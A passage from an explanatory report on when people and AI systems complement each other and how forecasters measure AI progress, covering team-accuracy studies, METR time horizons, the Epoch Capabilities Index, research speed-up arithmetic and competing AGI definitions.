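That becomes harder as machines improve. If the machine is right 99% of the time, it is also right in 96% of disagreements, and even someone who always chose correctly between the two answers would add only 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. This may partly explain why teams of people and chess programs eventually began losing to programs alone.

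The person's and the machine's errors may not be independent. If the machine is right whenever the person is, the ceiling is 90% and the person adds nothing, but if the two never fail on the same case, the ceiling is 100%. A machine can therefore be a better partner if its errors are unlike people's, though people are then also less likely to know when to overrule it.

Disagreement can be useful even when nobody knows who is right. In this example, when the two agree, they are right 97% of the time, so an organisation could accept those answers and send only the disagreements to a third reviewer. If the reviewer were right on 90% of the disagreements, overall accuracy would be about 95%.

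### What happened when people worked with AI

The consultant experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which gave the "jagged frontier" its name, shows how a good assistant can make skilled people perform worse. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes how 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group first did a task that measured their ability. The researchers then randomly assigned each consultant to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

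One assignment was to develop and launch a new product. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of its subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants in the lower half of the ability range improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

The other assignment was a case about brand strategy, in which the spreadsheets supported one answer and hints in the interview notes supported another. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got it right. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, and with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting, only 60% did. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the hints, and many consultants accepted its wrong answer. The introduction may have made them more confident in GPT-4 without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

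The experiment had no group in which GPT-4 worked alone, so it can't show whether consultants using GPT-4 outperformed both unaided consultants and GPT-4 alone. That is the test for complementarity, and it is much harder than outperforming an unaided person, which a team can easily do while still performing worse than the machine alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from over 100 experiments to compare human-AI teams with the better of the person or the AI working alone. On average, the teams did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team scored at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's solo results.

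The average combines gains and losses. Adding the AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI, but adding people made the AI's results worse when the AI was better. This fits the arithmetic of disagreements, since someone worse at the task will probably also be worse at telling when the machine is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in tasks that involved making decisions and better results in those that involved creating something. A person writing with AI can keep a good paragraph and rewrite a bad one, while a person making a decision can often only choose between two answers.

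Most of those experiments used AI that is now obsolete. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the evidence automatically as new studies appear. People fixed the protocol in advance, and AI agents find the papers, screen them and extract the results, a division of labour similar to the one Licklider described. In its October 2026 version, human-AI teams performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

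This looks worse than the 2024 figure, as one would expect if stronger AI leaves people less to add. But the two intervals overlap a great deal, so the difference is weak evidence that teams are getting worse. The newer result is better evidence that recent studies haven't reversed the original finding. Both results are averages over different ways of combining people and AI, many of which simply show a person the AI's advice and let the person decide, so neither means that people and AI can't work well together.

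### Users who can't see the gaps

People can reasonably follow bad advice when nothing distinguishes it from good advice. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans treats this as a problem of missing information about where a system is reliable.

In Gans's model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at scattered points. It estimates the answers between those points, and its error is largest in the middle of a wide gap. Gans compares this to a bridge held up by pylons, which sags where the pylons are far apart.

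Suppose the bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A walker who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge using the engineer's figure, but rightly refuse it using their own figure. If the known points are scattered completely at random, the effect is larger, and the average gap users experience is twice the ordinary average.

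Gans scores the benefit of relying on the AI as 1 − (expected squared error) / *q*, where *q* is higher when mistakes do less harm or are easier to check. Not using the AI scores 0. The squared error averages one-sixth of the length of the gap, so with *q* = 1 the average benefit is 0 at a gap of 6. The table gives the average benefit for a user who must accept or refuse the whole bridge, and for one who can see the spans and skip any that aren't worth the risk.

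| Spans | Can't see them | Can see them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 metres | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 and 4 metres | 0.43 | 0.43 |

With the longer spans, a bad tool becomes useful when users can see where the AI is reliable. The second row shows a better AI, with twice as many known points. Everyone now gains from using it, and seeing the spans adds no benefit because the AI is worth using even on the long ones. Its errors are as uneven as before in relative terms, and users still spend 80% of their time on the weaker parts.

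Users could also learn from experience where the gaps are, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. It is presumably slower when companies replace their models every few months, because the gaps change. Someone who has learned to avoid a model for legal questions may never notice that its successor is good at them.

Gans's model probably exaggerates how often people run into gaps in an AI's abilities. It assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly, whereas companies train their AI systems heavily on the tasks people request most. But this is little help to a consultant with an unusual case, and unusual cases are often the most important.

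### Building a better partner

One solution is to have a program decide who handles each case before anyone sees it. In the earlier example, the person is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 cases are routine and 200 are unusual. A second system, Machine B, is slightly less accurate overall than the first.

| | Routine cases | Unusual cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
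| Person | 81% | 76% | 80% |
| Machine A | 98% | 58% | 90% |
| Machine B | 99% | 44% | 88% |
| Machine A on routine cases, person on unusual ones | 98% | 76% | 93.6% |
| Machine B on routine cases, person on unusual ones | 99% | 76% | 94.4% |

The team with machine A is more accurate than either member alone, and the person handles only a fifth of the cases. But this works only if the program can identify the unusual cases. If it gave the person 200 cases at random, accuracy would fall to 88%, below machine A's accuracy alone. The program also has to predict the person's errors as well as the machine's, because handing over every case that is hard for the machine lowers accuracy if those cases are even harder for people.

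Gagan Bansal and colleagues argued in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021) that a less accurate machine can be a better partner than a more accurate one if more of its mistakes fall on cases that it hands over to a person. They assumed that the person either accepts a system's recommendation or solves the problem without it, and trained systems to maximise the expected value of the team's final decisions, minus a penalty for the person's time. On several real datasets, the most accurate system wasn't the best for the team. The improvement depends on how well the formula matches what people do, and real people may accept advice for worse reasons than it assumes.

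Chess is a purer test because programs are so much stronger than people. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Karim Hamade and colleagues studied two forms of team chess. In the first, chance decides which partner makes each move. In the second, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. An ordinary top engine is a poor partner because it plays as if a player of its own strength will make every later move. It may start a strong attack that its weaker partner then ruins.

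Hamade and colleagues built chess engines that allow for a weaker partner. These engines were worse than the top engine at ordinary chess, but their teams won more often. The experiment shows that being a good partner is a separate skill from being a good player, and ordinary benchmarks don't measure it. The weaker partners were also programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do with such an engine.

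People who are left with only the rare, difficult cases may lose the skill to handle them. Fitts's 1951 report urged great caution in assuming that people could watch over an automatic machine and take control when it broke down, and warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot could lose their skill at flying by hand. In the example above, the person's 76% on unusual cases may depend on years of practice with routine ones. If that figure fell below 58%, the team would do worse than machine A alone. An organisation might therefore give people some routine cases that the machine handles better, to keep them in practice.

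### Matching profiles to jobs

Sorting cases one by one requires a record of past errors, which an employer that hasn't yet bought a system won't have. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to help such employers by describing AI systems and jobs using the same list of capabilities.

For the AI systems, the researchers used Zhou and colleagues' method of rating what each question demands. Two language models rated about 19,500 questions on 18 capabilities, such as working memory and planning. Their ratings didn't match on two of the capabilities, and many of the others nearly always appeared together, so the researchers reduced the 18 to eight groups. They then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI.

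For the jobs, they surveyed employees and kept 410 responses, from fields ranging from warehouses to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their work and imagined building a robot helper for each, by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is then

*S* = *θ*₁^*w*₁ × *θ*₂^*w*₂ × … × *θ*ₙ^*w*ₙ,

where each *θ* is the system's level in one capability and each *w* is the share of points employees gave it. This is a weighted geometric mean, which gives weaknesses extra influence.

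All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. They did best at knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst at planning actions, working out how to use objects and keeping track of objects out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 work activities, from coding to building rapport. The method was meant to match different systems to different work, but on this evidence the matching hardly mattered, because most activities required similar capabilities and Gemini led in the capabilities where the systems differed most.

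The scores don't show whether a system can do a job. Employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the work required. Memory might be the most important capability for both a waiter and a barrister, but the barrister needs far more of it. Prunty and colleagues therefore offer the scores as a way to choose what to try first, not as a prediction of success. They also tested the models without the tools and memory that a company would normally add.

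Employees' answers may also make machines look more suitable than they are. Employees seldom chose capabilities such as spatial reasoning or keeping track of objects, perhaps because people use these without noticing. According to Moravec's paradox, these are often the skills that machines lack.

The biggest gap is that nobody has profiled the employees yet. An employer can use the scores to see which of six systems best suits an activity, but comparative advantage depends on how each system compares with the people who would otherwise do the work. Prunty and colleagues consider profiling people the most important next step. They could use a smaller selection of the same questions, since the full set of 19,500 would take an employee too long to answer.

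### Do uneven machines need people?

Unevenness might also affect how many jobs AI replaces. Morris and colleagues, who devised the jaggedness index, suggest that very uneven systems will tend to complement workers, because people's skills become more valuable where AI is weak. A smoother system might have little effect on jobs until it becomes cheaper than people for the quality it offers, and then replace workers quickly and on a large scale. They present this as a hypothesis and don't test it.

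AI can plausibly complement workers in jobs that mix tasks it does well with tasks it does badly. A system that drafts contracts perfectly but can't remember what the client wants still needs a lawyer, and the lawyer can serve more clients with its help. A system that is slightly worse than the lawyer at every task adds much less while it is expensive, and once it is good and cheap enough, it leaves no tasks that require the lawyer.

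But unevenness doesn't protect every job. Someone whose whole job consists of tasks a machine does well can lose it even if the machine can do nothing else, as the human calculators of the mid-20th century did. Morris and colleagues accept that an uneven system could replace workers in particular sectors if its weakest skills were good enough. A worker's risk depends on whether the machine's gaps fall inside that worker's job, which a single index of unevenness can't measure.

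Filling the gaps may also take very few people. Suppose a machine does nine hours of a ten-hour job and a person must still do the tenth. The person is essential and now ten times as productive, but the same amount of work needs only a tenth as many people. Employment stays the same only if customers want ten times as much work done. They might want that much more software if the price falls far enough, but hardly anyone would want ten times as many tax returns.

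AI that helps some workers can also weaken the position of others. In the consultant experiment, the less able half gained more from GPT-4. If two consultants scored 80 and 100 without AI, gains of 31% and 11% would take them to about 105 and 111. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 6, so there would be less reason to pay the better consultant much more, even though GPT-4 had replaced neither of them.

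Hernández-Orallo expects machines to displace workers more than replace them, with people moving to new tasks around the machines. He adds that society may reserve some work for people even when machines can do it, such as parts of a doctor's job. Past automation supports the view that new tasks appear. It is less clear that people will keep them, because machines can also learn to check and supervise. In the report-writing example, the machine was already twice as fast at checking.

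The hypothesis is therefore reasonable for a particular job but doubtful for the economy as a whole. Testing it would require capability profiles of people and machines for many occupations, followed by several years of data on employment and pay. If it is right, employment and pay should hold up better in jobs that combine tasks AI does well with tasks it does poorly than in jobs made up only of tasks it does well. They should then fall quickly once AI can do the remaining tasks well.

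## Forecasting with levels and profiles

If a job is secure only until AI masters its last few tasks, people in that job will want to know when that will happen. Most well-known forecasts instead give a date for AGI, and these dates are hard to compare or score.

### Why AGI dates are hard to score

Experts can give dates decades apart for targets that sound alike. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues interpret the second target as also requiring employers to adopt the machines. Even so, 69 years seems a long delay for adopting machines that outperform people at every task.

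Asking about the same definition in different ways can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Both dates had also moved closer since a survey just one year earlier, by 13 years for the first target and 48 for the second. Answers this unstable are weak evidence for any particular date, though they show that researchers had come to expect faster progress.

Counting the skills that AI has mastered isn't enough to predict when it will match people in the rest, because the count leaves out how far behind those skills are and how fast they are improving. Suppose a system is ahead of people in 80% of domains. If it is only slightly behind in the others, the next model may close the gap. But if the others include learning from experience over months, and nobody knows how to build that, the system could stay at 80% for decades.

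A threshold that requires AI to pass every task is well defined if the list of tasks, the human baseline and the marking rule are fixed. AI reaches the threshold on the day it passes the last task, and any forecast of an earlier date was wrong. This makes "every task" easier to score than "most tasks", but the date depends entirely on the skill AI is slowest to acquire.

The date also depends on whether skills improve together. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 90% chance of mastering each of ten skills by 2030. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance that AI masters all of them is

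0.9¹⁰ = 35%.

Suppose AGI requires several skills, each with a 90% chance of arriving by a given date. If the skills always arrive together, the chance of AGI by that date is also 90%, but if they arrive independently, it is lower. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the odds for every skill and still disagree about AGI. Three common ways of tracking progress rest on different assumptions about whether skills arrive together.

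### One index from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). No single benchmark can measure AI progress for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI "stitches" benchmarks together by using the scores of models tested on several of them to estimate how hard each one is.

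In a simplified version, every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a middle model scores 95% on it. The formula puts the middle model ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 units, ahead. If the middle model scores 50% on a hard test and a new model scores 95%, the new model is about 2.9 units ahead of the middle model and 5.9 units ahead of the old one, although the old and new models never took the same test. In the real index, some benchmarks have steeper curves than others.

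The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*). According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. One of those models, o1-mini, scored about 137, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later, which fits the trend.

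Using a single index assumes that one underlying ability explains most of a model's results. This works fairly well for ranking models, because their scores are strongly correlated, but it hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also gives separate indices for mathematics, where Astra scored 170, and software engineering, where it scored 164. Claude Fable 5.1 was behind Astra overall, at 164, but ahead in software engineering, at 167. At a rate of 14 points a year, the six-point gap between Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress.

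The index is also a poor guide to whether progress is speeding up. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale. A straight line on Epoch AI's chart would mean accelerating progress if each point on the ECI represented slightly more ability than the last, and slowing progress if each represented slightly less. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone. Lewis's objection applies to claims about the size of an improvement, but not to claims about which model is better.

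The index also has no point that marks human level. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### The length of task a system can finish

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks systems can complete, based on how long each task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers fit a curve to each system's successes and failures, then find the task length at which it should succeed half the time, called its 50% time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts this horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

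In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year by about the middle of 2028.

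Long tasks are the hardest to measure. In January, METR (2026) expanded its tests to 228 tasks. Of these, 31 were at least eight hours long, but testers had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Harder tasks have since extended the range tested, but extrapolating to a working year still goes far beyond it.

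An AI system can't necessarily do everything a person can do within its time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, its average success rate was about half, but it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other domains, METR found similar exponential growth but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The method can still work for AI in general, but only if skills improve at similar rates from their different starting points. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year, so a skill with a horizon 100 times shorter than software's is only two years behind. But if that skill's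 horizon doubles just once a year, it will take more than six and a half years to reach software's current level.

Critics doubt that the chart describes ordinary work, even in software. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times came from a small, biased sample of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, which show much shorter task lengths. METR itself says that AI does worse on messy tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. The doubling time is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving at well-specified technical work than of how much of a programmer's job it can do.

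### Separate milestones for coding and research

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts AI skills in stages. Its model first estimates when AI will fully automate coding. The speed of progress after that depends heavily on research taste, meaning judgement about which problems to study, which experiments to run and what their results show.

This approach allows skills to arrive years apart, and if a prediction fails, a forecaster can see which step was wrong. It still links the skills, because research taste improves by a certain amount for each unit of general capability. It also draws on METR's chart, and Witkin quotes the project as calling METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The extra detail requires more guesses, since until recently forecasters had to set the figures for research taste by expert judgement.

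### What the remaining work does to the total

Separate milestones matter because a single slow step can limit the whole process. If AI automates a share *p* of the work and does that share *s* times as fast, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, and AI can do 90 of them 100 times as fast. Those 90 hours shrink to 0.9, but the other 10 stay the same, so the project takes 10.9 hours and the speed-up is about 9. If AI can do 99 of the hours at that rate, the project takes 1.99 hours and the speed-up is about 50.

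| Share automated | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

Automating 90% of the project makes it about nine times as fast, and going from 90% to 99% makes it more than five times faster again. A forecaster who watches only the average skill would see little change between those two points. At 90% automation, making AI infinitely fast would barely help, so improving AI's strongest skills would add almost nothing until its weakest ones caught up.

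The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the mix of work stays the same, but people can change how they work. A laboratory where coding takes almost no effort might write thousands of simulations to avoid a few slow experiments, which would raise the total speedup above the formula's figure. The slow steps could also take longer than before if people have to review far more code.

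### Applying the formula to AI research

Anthropic is a rough real-world example. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

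If both figures were exact and AI caused the whole acceleration, the formula would imply that AI was speeding up only about 52% of the work:

1 / (0.48 + 0.52/12) = 1.9.

This is only an illustration. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews, and people may count extra work that they wouldn't have done by hand. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that METR puts the acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that guess from the public version.

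METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to prevent further progress. A slow step can still hold back overall progress without stopping it.

Running experiments is likely to be one slow step, because it takes computing time however quickly AI writes the code. Choosing experiments better could reduce the number needed. *TasteVal* measures this skill with eight AI research problems. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed AI agent writes the code and runs it. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the best human expert 40, its multiplier is 2.

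In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

To see what this could do to research as a whole, suppose that 30% of the time goes to coding, 50% to experiments and 20% to choosing problems and other human work. AI does the coding 100 times as fast and doesn't speed up the last part at all. Dividing each share by its own speed-up gives these totals:

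| How well AI chooses experiments | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| As well as the experts | 1.4 |
| 2.3 times as efficiently | 2.4 |
| 9.2 times as efficiently (two more doublings) | 3.9 |
| So well that experiments take no time | 4.9 |

The invented shares and the measurement uncertainty both matter a great deal here. Using the two ends of the confidence interval instead of 2.3 gives totals of 1.6 and 3.2. However large the multiplier, the remaining 20% keeps the total below 5.

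*TasteVal*'s tasks are also easier to check than most research. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The second figure is probably too low, because the experts had been able to see their scores, and with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

The quality of the final result has improved much more slowly than the speed of reaching a given result. Quality, measured against the experts' results, has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 final submissions examined contained a newly invented method, and neither did the human experts' submissions. The test therefore hardly measures invention, and its results aren't evidence that models are less inventive than people.

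### Choosing what to study

*TasteVal* gives the model its research problem, so it leaves out the choice of problem. Other tests suggest that this is a weaker skill:

- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that human researchers went on to publish in four areas of computing. The AI proposals fell well short, mainly because they didn't turn promising directions into the concrete approaches that researchers pursued.
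- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin toss.

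Two of these tests score models against human choices, so they would penalise a model with better taste than the researchers. Hall and Myers's result is harder to explain that way, because the same models did well at design.

The gap affects forecasts of superintelligence (ASI). *TasteVal* put its measured rate of improvement into the AI Futures Project's model, using project leader Daniel Kokotajlo's settings. The median date for ASI, as that model defines it, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of ASI before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. The new forecast assumes that AI is improving as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments. The three tests show that AI is worse at choosing problems, but they don't measure how fast it is improving, so the earlier date could still be right.

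Partial automation also changes the result of a second forecasting model, which describes the conditions under which AI research could keep accelerating without more people or chips. With full automation, *TasteVal*'s figures imply that this is possible under most of the model's assumptions. If a third of research spending still goes to people, it is possible under far fewer of them, and under none if experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

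### A benchmark that fell quickly, and skills that didn't

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how badly a forecast based on current scores can fail. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched this mathematics test in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Between those dates, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the original version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.5 then scored about 75% and Fable 5 88% on the revised version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

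The revision explains only a little of the rise. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes corrections across all four tiers. If the same share of Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the whole test would have been about 9% on the remaining problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems, which is a reason for caution about its own scores. But Fable 5 comes from a rival company, so OpenAI's access can't explain most of the improvement either.

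Other skills improved less over the same period. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. *TasteVal* had models predict the results of 1,173 experiments. The best model had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the lowest error that random variation allows, and at the current rate, models won't close 90% of it until about October 2030. Tier 4 results would have led a forecaster to expect far too much progress at research in general, and the board game results would have led them to expect far too little in mathematics.

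AI progress can be ahead of a scenario on one measure and behind it on another. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi puts the speed-up in research at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam finds that the length of tasks AI completes reliably inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the same scenario predicted.

Forecasts about a single measure are easier to check. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Her forecast was specific enough that by March she had decided it was much too low, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's figure of about a working week is near the top of her range, although METR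 had changed its tests in the meantime.

### AGI forecasts and their definitions

The best-known AGI forecasts look contradictory until their definitions are set beside them.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Median AI researcher surveyed | 2047 | Machines outperform people at every task |
| February 2026 | Demis Hassabis | 2031 to 2034 | AI rivals human intelligence, without today's uneven abilities |
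| March 2026 | Jensen Huang | Already here | AI can create a billion-dollar company |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman | About now | AI outperforms people at most economically valuable work |
| September 2026 | Shane Legg | 50% chance by 2028 | AI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do |

Observer (2026) reports that Hassabis gave his estimate of five to eight years at a summit in New Delhi. He wanted AI to become more consistent, plan over longer periods and keep learning after its release. He also expected AGI to show "true creativity", which in science means asking the right questions as well as solving a known conjecture.

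Seven months later, Brockman predicted that people looking back would date AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to Astra itself, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. This doesn't refute Hassabis, whose definition is stricter. Evidence that AI still chooses research questions badly suggests that his creativity condition remained unmet in late 2026. AI's success with famous mathematical problems doesn't show otherwise, since mathematicians had posed those problems long before. But Hassabis named no test for the creativity condition, so people could still be arguing in 2034 about whether he was right.

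Legg gives an earlier date than Hassabis, although both work at Google DeepMind. The two dates are compatible because Legg's minimal AGI needs only typical human abilities. He proposes checking whether a system has reached it by searching for tasks the system can't do. Observer also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested AGI could arrive by the end of the decade and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks it may come sooner, but doesn't say how either man defines AGI.

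Definitions don't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They recommend that governments choose observable triggers for revising their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself. If METR's trend continues, AI will reach a 50% success rate on two-week tasks in about March 2027, though METR's tasks are tidier than most real projects.
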